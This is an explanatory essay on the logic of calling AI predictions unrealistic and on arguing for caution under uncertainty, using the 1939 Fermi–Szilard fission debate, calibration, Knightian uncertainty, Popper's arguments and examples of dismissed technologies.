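# Judging AI predictions unrealistic, and the case for caution when AI progress is uncertain

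## What is the dispute about?

People often call predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) unrealistic. Those who take the predictions seriously tend to respond with two arguments. The first is that nobody can call a prediction unrealistic without knowing the future. The second is that society should be careful because nobody knows the future. The two arguments usually appear together, but each has its own weaknesses. Both relate to older work in the philosophy of probability, research on forecasting and the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A 1939 conversation between three physicists, which writers on AI risk often retell, helps show how the arguments differ.

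### The exchange of 1939

In January 1939, physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when it absorbs a neutron, a process that became known as fission. If each split also released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933. In December 1938 he had given up and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea, because he could not make it work.

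Szilard now wanted to keep the possibility secret from German scientists. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

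The dialogue comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes he recorded around 1960, about twenty years after the event and several years after Fermi's death. The exact words therefore depend on one participant's memory. The events that followed are better established. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, detected neutrons from fission, and Fermi's own experiment soon confirmed the result. On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago that included Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

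### Conservative predictions and conservative actions

Szilard thought that he and Fermi had differed from the first day. Both wanted to be conservative, but for Fermi "the conservative thing was to play down the possibility", while for Szilard it was "to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions". Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes another of Szilard's remarks, that the two men rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". This slightly understates their disagreement about physics. On hearing of fission, Szilard had concluded at once that the fragments must give off neutrons, which Fermi thought unlikely.

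Still, the word "conservative" was being used in two senses. A conservative prediction stays close to what is familiar and well attested, while a conservative action leaves people safe if the prediction turns out wrong. An engineer can expect an ordinary river level next year and still build the dyke for the worst flood in a thousand years without contradicting herself.

Fermi came close to this combination himself, briefly changing what he did while he seems to have kept much the same beliefs. In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, pressed him to hold back the Columbia results. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority. When he learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published, he wanted to publish too. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer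 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes Fermi as reconsidering straight after Rabi's retort. Szilard's own account doesn't mention Fermi changing his mind then.

### Two arguments that can come apart

The claim that nobody can call a prediction unrealistic without knowing the future is an objection to dismissal, while the claim that people should be careful because nobody knows is a case for caution. Rabi made only the second kind of argument. He accepted Fermi's estimate of ten percent and pointed to the stakes, without claiming that the future was unknowable. His point would have been just as good if Fermi had proved that the chance was exactly one in ten.

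The objection can also be correct even if the case for caution fails. Even if nobody could have known in January 1939 whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction, it does not follow that physicists should have stopped publishing. They could not rule out many other calamities either, and secrecy had drawbacks. Weart's history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a scientific tradition in which even researchers who worried about the consequences of their work believed that secrecy would slow and corrupt science.

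Advice to be careful also doesn't settle what to do. In the spring of 1939, Szilard's precaution was to keep silent, but by August it was to draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt then appointed a committee on uranium. Fear of a German bomb had led Szilard to promote the research that eventually produced an American one. Anyone who calls for caution has to say which danger they fear and which measure they propose, and then compare that measure with the alternatives. The precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting before science is certain, is one attempt to make that comparison more rigorous.

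Some people who warn about AI reject the broadest form of the case for caution, which holds that every remote possibility deserves worry if it could kill us. *If Anyone Builds It* expressly rejects this claim. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, refuses to plan around a one-in-10,000 chance of an enormous payoff. His objection to Fermi is that the ten percent estimate was itself too low.

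### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

Someone who calls an AI prediction "unrealistic" may mean that the predicted event is impossible, that it is very improbable, that no evidence supports it, or that it will not happen as soon as predicted.

To call something impossible is to say that the laws of nature or logic rule it out. Beryllium, for example, cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard thought in the mid-1930s that it might, partly because physicists were using a wrong published value for the mass of helium. The leading British physicists considered his scheme unworkable, and Weart grants that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. But they would have been wrong to conclude that no element could sustain a chain reaction, because ruling out one route to an outcome does not rule out the others.

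"Very improbable" is a weaker charge, and it concedes that the event could happen. Fermi's ten percent hardly qualifies, which was Rabi's point.

A person who says that a prediction lacks evidence is describing what is known now. In January 1939 nobody had observed neutrons coming out of fission, and Fermi could fairly have said so. How much that lack of evidence should count depends on whether anyone would have seen the neutrons by then if they existed. Yudkowsky argues that even if chain reactions were possible, one would not strongly expect an earlier experiment to have proved it. Fission had been discovered only weeks before. Zinn had already built suitable equipment at Columbia, and once Szilard had rented a gram of radium and received a block of beryllium from England, the two men found the neutrons in an afternoon.

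"Too soon" is an objection only to the date. Joliot's group, like Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, thought that an atomic bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. Weart judges them entirely correct about the bomb as people then imagined it, with tons of natural uranium. The bombs of 1945 used the rare isotope uranium-235, which nobody in early 1939 seriously expected to separate in quantity, and plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. The doubters' argument was sound for one design, but they still got the date wrong. Szilard could not have given the date either. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, points out that no warning written in 1939 could have said that the first weapon would be ready in six years. It adds that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off.

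When people in this dispute talk past one another, it is often because they are answering the wrong one of these charges. For example, showing that physics permits something does not answer the claim that it will not happen this decade.

### What a probability means

Fermi's ten percent was a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A degree of belief of 0.1 is the confidence one should have of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The figure was not a frequency, because uranium either would sustain a chain reaction or would not, and there were no repeated trials to count.

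Stating odds as numbers helps because people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about how likely the event is. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65 percent. His colleagues gave him figures from 20 to 80 percent, according to Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin (2018) in the *Harvard Business Review*. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for a small, fixed set of terms for expressing odds. Rabi's question to Fermi likewise got him to put a number on his words.

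Once someone has given a probability, others can ask how well calibrated that person is, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives ten percent to each of 200 events should see about 20 of them occur. A single forecast is little evidence of calibration. Fermi gave the chain reaction a ten percent chance, and it worked. If a colleague had given it 50 percent, the result would favor the colleague by five to one. That would be some evidence against Fermi's judgment, but far from a refutation.

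One common way to arrive at a figure like ten percent is to start with a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. For rain on a wedding day in June, the class might be that date in each of the last 30 years. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within the class, so if it rained in nine of those years, the base rate is 30 percent. But every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ. Yudkowsky imagines a skeptic who classes the chain reaction with "amazing new energy sources", or Szilard with people who believe that the fate of the world depends on them, and gets a tiny probability either way. A physicist could instead have used the class of nuclear reactions that the known masses and charges allow, and would have reached a very different estimate.

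Yudkowsky goes further and says that, so far as he knows, Fermi had no physical reason for a figure as low as ten percent. He suspects Fermi would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. This seems too harsh. According to Weart, Fermi doubted that a fission would release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. The margin was also small. Each fission has to cause more than one further fission on average, and the best achievable value with natural uranium and graphite is about 1.1. In the early experiments, physicists had to multiply three measured quantities, each with an error of around 20 percent, for a combined error of about 35 percent. They could learn almost nothing from a result of 0.9 or 1.1. Yudkowsky's criticism is stronger against Fermi's doubt that fission released neutrons at all, because Szilard had a direct physical argument and the test was quick.

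### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of why some probabilities are harder to trust than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't know this, generally because the case is so unusual that no group of similar cases exists. In the terms above, such a case has no reference class and therefore no base rate.

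Knight observed that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into a probability, expressed as so many successes in so many trials, and "feels" toward it as toward any other odds. Fermi did this when Rabi pressed him. Knight wrote that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person acts in an isolated case. He held only that such a number lacks the backing that an insurer's tables have. Readers who cite him to show that one may not put a number on a unique event overlook these remarks a few lines later.

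Deep uncertainty is a broader condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how actions lead to them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American policy research organization RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The physicists of 1939 faced most of these problems. They lacked the key measurements, could not have listed a plutonium bomb among the possible outcomes, and disagreed about whether secrecy would hinder Germany or only slow physics research.

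### Which claims about AI are at issue

Some of the AI predictions that people call unrealistic are about dates, such as the year in which AI will match human experts. Others are about what AI will be able to do, regardless of when, or about its effects on jobs and wages. The most serious are predictions of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Someone can accept one kind of prediction and reject another, because what an AI system can do (its capability) is separate from how widely and quickly people use it (its diffusion).

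*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The sentence "AI will replace human workers" could refer to either forecast, even though the two are 69 years apart.

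Predicting catastrophe requires further premises about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them. If Anyone Builds It urges action despite uncertainty about timing, but it claims to know already that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal. This differs from arguing for caution because nobody knows what will happen, and the difficulty of predicting the date will not persuade anyone who doubts that such AI would be lethal.

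Clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. The field also lacks resolved forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) that could be used to check anyone's calibration. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that governments prepare responses to plausible and serious scenarios before anyone agrees on the odds, as defense planners do for a possible war.

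## Does calling a prediction unrealistic require knowing the future?

People who object to the dismissal of AI predictions rarely spell their argument out. In full it goes something like this:

1. To call a prediction unrealistic is to say that the event will not happen.
2. Nobody should say that an event will not happen unless they know that it will not.
3. To know that an event will not happen, a person would have to know the future.
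4. Nobody knows the future.
5. So nobody should call a prediction unrealistic.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false of most people who call a prediction unrealistic. They mean that the event is improbable, and a probability is a judgment about the evidence available now. An insurer might look at a house's wiring and the records of similar houses, then estimate a one in 2,000 chance that the house will burn down next year. She can make that estimate without knowing whether the house will burn, and if it does, the estimate may still have been the right one to make.

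A defender could repair premise 1 by taking "unrealistic" to mean "certain not to happen". The argument would then apply to many people, since people often say "AI will never do that". But this reading creates a problem for premise 3, because people sometimes know from a law or a proof what will not happen. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, so anyone can say today that no student will find such a method in 2100. Few AI predictions contradict a theorem or a law of nature, so someone who calls one certain to fail needs far more evidence than someone who calls it unlikely, and usually doesn't have it.

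Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two readings of "unrealistic". Premise 2 sounds right when the word means "certain not to happen", but people then apply the conclusion to someone like Fermi, who used "remote" to mean a ten percent chance.

### The same argument turned on warnings

If the argument were sound, it would also show that nobody should call a prediction realistic. Its premises are just as plausible with "realistic" in place of "unrealistic" and "will happen" in place of "will not happen". People use the argument to defend warnings about AI, but it would also rule out saying that AI will probably surpass human experts by 2035, or that there is a serious chance of it killing everyone.

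The person giving the warning could avoid the need for foresight by claiming only that a catastrophe is possible, but the skeptic can agree with that. It is also possible that AI research will stall for a century, or that an AI system will cure every cancer next year. Possibility alone is no reason to plan for one of these futures over the others. To justify planning for catastrophe in particular, the person has to argue either that it is more likely than most futures people can imagine, which is a judgment of probability, or that the stakes are higher, which was Rabi's point.

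Skeptics about AI danger already use a version of the argument against those who warn of it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), describes how its writer believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed the writer's mind. A critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, fitted the new view. *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem*, from the same forum, argues more bluntly that any prediction about nuclear war or the discovery of artificial general intelligence is really a prophecy, because it has to leave a gap of unknowable size for what people will discover in the meantime. Vaden Masrani argues similarly in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could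 save one hundred billion trillion lives* against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

If these writers are right, confident reassurance about AI is also prophecy. But they have a better argument than the five-step one, and it comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper argued against "historicism", his name for theories that claim to have found the laws by which history must unfold. Marxism was his leading example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails.

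The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and no longer a future discovery. Popper admitted that his reasoning was not a proof. In 1982 he published a formal proof in *The Open Universe*, which aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor would finish the work only once it had the result, when there would be nothing left to predict.

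McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, describes how Thomas Malthus reasoned from the science of his day that a growing population would soon outrun its food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. McDonough adds that Marx undermined his own forecast by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and fix them. Warnings about AI may also change the outcomes they predict. If people heed a warning and nothing terrible happens, the outcome alone won't show whether the warning was mistaken.

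The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain what a wheel is, she has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and by doing so she invents it herself. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting "radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent". The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists three other reasons he gave for why human affairs are hard to predict: people cannot foresee some of their own future choices, social life resembles a game in which each player responds to the others, and small accidents can have large effects.

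Both arguments succeed against anyone who claims to know the content of a future discovery. But the wheel is an unusually favorable example, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. For many inventions, people can say what the thing would do long before anyone knows how to build it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone found an element that would sustain one. Similarly, "a machine that can do any office job as well as a trained person" describes what the machine would do without specifying its design. MacIntyre's argument therefore does not apply to most predictions about AI capabilities, though it would count against someone who claimed to know which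 undiscovered method will produce them.

Mises Wire also attacks Popper's logic. Popper in effect defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later and don't know now. It follows trivially that nobody has any of it now, but not that there will be any, or that nobody can correctly guess what later scientists will accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam has any such questions. The objection seems right as a point of logic. It weakens Popper's argument less than it may appear to, since the article grants that unforeseen knowledge has shaped the past and will probably shape the future. That is still a strong generalization from history, and it gives forecasters a reason to widen their estimates rather than to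 give up making them.

Several kinds of prediction remain possible. Ballor observes that one can expect radical innovations to keep coming without knowing what they will be. A drug company similarly uses past approval rates to estimate how many of its experimental compounds will reach patients, though it can't say which. One can also rule out some discoveries, as Wantzel did with a proof, although a physical law is a less secure basis because later physicists may revise it. And Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Climate projections, for example, give the warming to expect for a given quantity of emissions. Much AI forecasting likewise estimates what models could do if spending on computing keeps rising and the returns to it hold up. People can then argue about how likely those conditions are.

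Deutsch goes further than Popper. According to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a post that summarizes his view, he thinks people can't validly use even the concept of probability when the outcome depends on ideas nobody has had yet. In such cases, they don't know the possible outcomes, the steps that lead to them or the options they will have along the way.

A common reply is that this argument proves too much. A commenter whom Masrani quotes in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* said that if such arguments were right, he could not estimate how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day. MacIntyre had argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the social sciences deal with things that lack the kind of predictability scientific explanation needs. Morrison made a similar objection to him in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific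 Prediction?* (1972), replying that if this were correct, nobody could scientifically predict anything social. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre does accept a more modest kind of predictability, which people need to plan their lives.

Deutsch could answer that a guest who stays home with a cold has not created new knowledge, so the party falls outside his argument. That is fair, but it makes the question one of degree, because most events depend partly on new ideas and partly on things already under way, such as data centers under construction or methods that engineers are still refining. It is hard to see why probability estimates should be legitimate up to some level of dependence on new ideas and meaningless beyond it. More plausibly, they get rougher as the dependence grows.

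Deutsch also holds that such predictions tend to be pessimistic, because people can foresee problems but not the solutions that nobody has found yet. But future knowledge also brings new dangers, as the plutonium bomb once was.

The best version of the objection to dismissal is narrower than the five-step version. Someone who calls a prediction unrealistic because no known method would achieve it assumes that nobody will find another method. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and quantum theory and relativity followed by 1905. Michelson could have done better without foreseeing relativity if he had left more room for physics he had not thought of. The further ahead someone looks,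 the more room they should leave.

### One hundred unrealistic claims

One way to test whether a critic is overconfident in dismissing predictions is to compare her probabilities with what happens. Suppose she writes down a 2 percent chance of coming true within ten years for each of 100 claims about future technology that she finds unrealistic. Suppose also that the claims are independent, meaning that the success of one makes no other more or less likely. If her probabilities are right, about two of the claims should come true (100 × 0.02). If ten come true instead, that is evidence that she was overconfident.

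Chance could explain a small excess. If the true rate is 2 percent, the critic has a 13 percent chance of seeing no claims come true, an 82 percent chance of seeing one to four, and about a 5 percent chance of seeing five or more. The chance of seeing ten or more is about 0.003 percent, or one in 29,000. If a rival had given each claim a 10 percent chance, the result would favor the rival's figure over the critic's by more than 4,000 to one.

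So the critic was badly calibrated, and finding that out didn't require knowing the future. Neither the rival nor the person who counted the successful claims knew in advance which ten they would be. They needed written probabilities, a deadline, and to wait until it passed. Few people who call AI predictions unrealistic supply written probabilities and a deadline, which makes it hard to show when they are wrong or to credit them when they are right.

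A single success is much weaker evidence. Even a calibrated critic has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one of her 100 claims come true, so anyone who searches her record for an embarrassing miss will probably find one. Stories about experts who scoffed at an invention just before it appeared tend to come from this kind of search. A claim chosen in advance provides better evidence, but one case is still limited evidence, as with Fermi's ten percent. Suppose an onlooker initially favors the critic's 2 percent over the rival's 10 percent by nine to one. A success is five times as probable on the rival's figure, so the onlooker should still favor the critic, by nine to five.

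The assumption of independence matters more than it seems to, especially for AI. Suppose that all 100 claims depend on whether AI progress speeds up sharply, and the critic gives that a 10 percent chance. If it does speed up, each claim has a 20 percent chance of coming true, and otherwise none of them will. Each claim still has a 2 percent chance overall (0.1 × 0.2), and the critic still expects two to come true on average. But the chance that ten or more come true is now about one in ten, instead of one in 29,000. So if many claims from one field come true, the critic may have made a single mistake about how fast the field would move, or she may have made no mistake and something unlikely happened. It would be fairer to judge her on claims from several unrelated fields.

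### Who owes the evidence?

Each side in these disputes often says that the burden of proof lies with the other. In law, the burden of proof determines how a court should rule when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits, because lawmakers have decided that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. An acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant is probably innocent, since the burden depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A similar argument for placing the burden on the builders of risky technology is an argument for precaution, and doesn't show how probable the danger is.

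When people disagree only about probability, a sensible rule is that they owe reasons for whatever they assert. Saying that something has a 2 percent chance requires support just as saying it has a 90 percent chance does. Someone who says "your argument hasn't persuaded me" owes less, because she only has to explain where the argument falls short. But "nobody can predict anything about this" is a claim about every possible source of evidence, so it needs a defense too, though people who say it often act as though modesty excused them from giving one.

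A better reason to ask more of the person making the prediction is that predictions tend to be detailed. A scenario that needs five developments in a row, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, has only a 33 percent chance of happening in full. Bertrand Russell's teapot, supposedly orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars and too small for any telescope to see, is an extreme case. It is unlikely even though nobody has evidence against it, because it is a very specific object in a very specific place and nobody knows of any way it could have got there. This reasoning does not always favor the skeptic, however. The prediction that AI will change very little over the next thirty years also requires many things to go a certain way, even if it may sound like the cautious default. Research could advance along many routes, and all of them would have to yield little.

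The teapot also shows that having no evidence for a claim is different from having evidence against it. As with the fission neutrons that nobody had seen in January 1939, how much the lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on whether anyone would have found evidence by now if the claim were true. In probability theory, the odds on the claim after an unsuccessful search equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance of finding nothing if the claim is true and divided by the chance of finding nothing if it is false.

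Suppose engineers think there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, that a new AI model can break into a certain kind of computer system. They run a test that would detect the ability nine times out of ten if the model had it, and that never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, or one to forty, which is a probability of about 2.4 percent. If the test would detect the ability only one time in ten, the same result would lower the probability from 20 percent to just over 18. In either case, the engineers could truthfully report that they found no evidence of the ability.

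Early signs are the evidence to look for when judging a prediction. If AI systems were going to take over most scientific research within two years, we would expect them to be doing much of it already, but there might be little to see yet if this were forty years away. A lack of early signs is therefore good evidence against the two-year prediction but poor evidence against the forty-year one.

### Does ignorance mean fifty percent?

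Under the principle of indifference, an old rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helped to make standard, someone with no evidence favoring any possibility over another should give them all the same probability. People sometimes apply this rule carelessly, concluding that an event must have a 50 percent chance because nobody knows whether it will happen and it will either happen or not.

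The rule works well for dice. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, and nobody thinks the chance is a half because it will either land on six or not. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani quotes another comment, which points out that one could divide up the throws endlessly, for instance by what someone shouts while the die is in the air, and the answer should still be one in six. It stays the same because people know that the six faces are alike in every way that affects the throw, but they have no comparable knowledge about the future of AI.

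Without such knowledge, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, even when the information about AI stays the same. Take the claim that AI will outperform people at every task before 2050. If the possibilities are "before 2050" and "not before 2050", the rule gives 50 percent. If they are "before 2050", "later" and "never", it gives 33 percent. If they are "before 2030", "in the 2030s", "in the 2040s", "in 2050 or later" and "never", it gives 60 percent, because three of the five fall before 2050.

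Assigning 50 percent to every uncertain claim leads to contradiction. The claims that AI will first reach this level in the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s would each get 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent, although at most one can be true.

The trouble also arises without a badly chosen list. Suppose all anyone knows is that a research program will take between 10 and 40 years. Spreading the probability evenly over the years gives a chance of 10 out of 30, or one third, that it finishes within 20. But the probability could equally be spread over the program's average speed. A program that takes 40 years completes 2.5 percent of the work per year, one that takes 20 years completes 5 percent, and one that takes 10 years completes 10 percent. Spreading the probability evenly over these speeds gives a chance of 5 out of 7.5, or two thirds, that the program averages at least 5 percent and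 so finishes within 20 years. The chance has doubled, even though both calculations start from the same information.

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed resolving such puzzles by looking for the answer that stays the same under every equivalent description of the problem. Here that means spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time, so that each doubling gets an equal share. If the program will take between 10 and 40 years, the chance of finishing within 20 is 50 percent, because 20 is one doubling from each end. The chance of finishing within 15 years is 29 percent. If the program could take up to 160 years, the chance of finishing within 20 would drop to 25 percent. The answer therefore depends on the shortest and longest times assumed, which a person who knew nothing about the program could not have supplied.

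## What grounds are good enough to dismiss a prediction about technology?

Anyone who calls a prediction improbable owes a reason for it. The best reasons exclude every way of reaching the predicted result, and the worst exclude only the ways the speaker has thought of. From strongest to weakest, the usual grounds are:

1. A proof or physical limit: no method can do it.
2. A measured bottleneck: someone has measured a quantity that stands in the way.
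3. A base rate: most similar predictions have failed.
4. A trend: progress has been too slow to get there in time.
5. "Nobody knows how to do it."
6. "It sounds like science fiction."

The order of these grounds is rough, since a base rate from hundreds of well-matched cases is a better reason to dismiss a prediction than a bottleneck measured on the wrong machine.

### Limits that someone has proved

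A matrix is a grid of numbers, and much of the computing in graphics and AI consists of multiplying matrices. The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Since 1969 mathematicians have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. It cannot be below 2, because the computer has to produce each of the n² entries in the answer.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal models that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, any circuit for the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million operations, five times n², and the ratio grows with n. The proof works by contradiction, showing that a lower exponent would let someone compress the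 circuits that check lists for repeated entries to a size that is provably too small.

So if a company promises in 2035 to multiply any two matrices exactly in about n² arithmetic steps, people can reject the promise today without any foresight. The theorem rules out little else, because it allows approximate answers, shortcuts for matrices that are mostly zeros, and faster chips. It is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a forecast that AI training will become ten times cheaper.

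Before the proof, most experts thought the opposite, that about n² steps would turn out to be enough, IFLScience reported. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes opinions about an exponent of 2 to "a sense of how the world should be". According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. A proof that no method can do better is the strongest ground for dismissing a prediction, but such proofs are rare.

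People sometimes treat an assumption as if it were proven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers used it to conclude that other problems have no fast solution. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved the hypothesis false, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* describes. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that about 50 of his own papers might need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Even if the reasoning in those papers is correct, they give no reason to call a faster method impossible, because their conclusions depend on the hypothesis.

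### Bottlenecks that belonged to one method

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech in Leicester. According to the *Times* report reprinted by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power "from transformation of these atoms" was "talking moonshine". He had a measurement to support this, though people often quote the remark as a failure of imagination. The year before, his colleagues in Cambridge had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released.

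He was right about that machine, and nobody has since drawn useful power from one like it. A chain reaction instead uses neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because they carry no electric charge, and it produces the neutrons it needs to continue. Szilard thought of the idea the day after the speech, according to an essay in UnHerd. The neutron was already known by then, since James Chadwick had discovered it in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932.

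Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. Some of the overreach came from the press. The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine, although the result applied to only one method.

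J. Harrington argued the same way in *Scientific American* in May 1940, more than a year after the discovery of fission, in an article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Physicists in France had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, but it had died out. Harrington explained that the released neutrons were too fast to split many more nuclei. The French team warned that this might hold only for their own experiment. Harrington reported the warning but added that "most scientists agreed that it was very likely true in general". Thirty-one months later, Fermi's team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

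Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, analyzes the article in a blog post, *Don't Worry*. He thinks solid evidence against something under known conditions supports a wider claim only if (1) nobody can change the conditions, (2) the result extends smoothly to other conditions, or (3) the impossibility is relevant to the risk. Sandberg joins these with "or", but the third seems to be a separate requirement, because a result can be relevant to the risk and still fail to hold outside the laboratory.

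Harrington's argument failed on the first two. Engineers deliberately changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons with graphite in reactors and by using materials in bombs that fast neutrons can split. The result also didn't extend smoothly. If each fission causes an average of 0.9 further fissions, 1,000 fissions dwindle to less than one after 80 rounds, but at 1.1 they grow to about two million. Watching a reaction fade therefore gives little hint that a small change in the setup would make it explode.

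### A current claim about what AI cannot do

Sandberg sees the same pattern in the argument that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. His conditions can also be applied to a more exact claim, made by Sikka and Sikka (2025) in *Hallucination Stations*, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. An LLM handles text in small pieces called tokens. For a prompt of N tokens, it performs roughly N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Sikka and Sikka reason that if a task needs more operations than that, the model will get it wrong or be right only by accident. They conclude that agents built on LLMs have the same limit, and that one LLM generally cannot check another's work on such tasks.

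The core argument is sound, since a task that needs a billion steps can't be done in a million. But matrix multiplication, one of the main examples, doesn't fit it. A prompt that spells out two n-by-n matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. For n = 100, the school method takes a million multiplications, while the model has at least 400 million operations available, even before multiplying by d. An LLM may well get the calculation wrong, but the operation count doesn't explain why.

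Grounds for dismissing a prediction are weaker if someone can change the conditions they depend on. Sikka and Sikka point to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks it takes 2^D − 1 moves. Researchers at Apple had found in 2025 that leading models usually solved it with five or six disks, but that success fell to zero as more were added. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system of fairly small LLMs to solve it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

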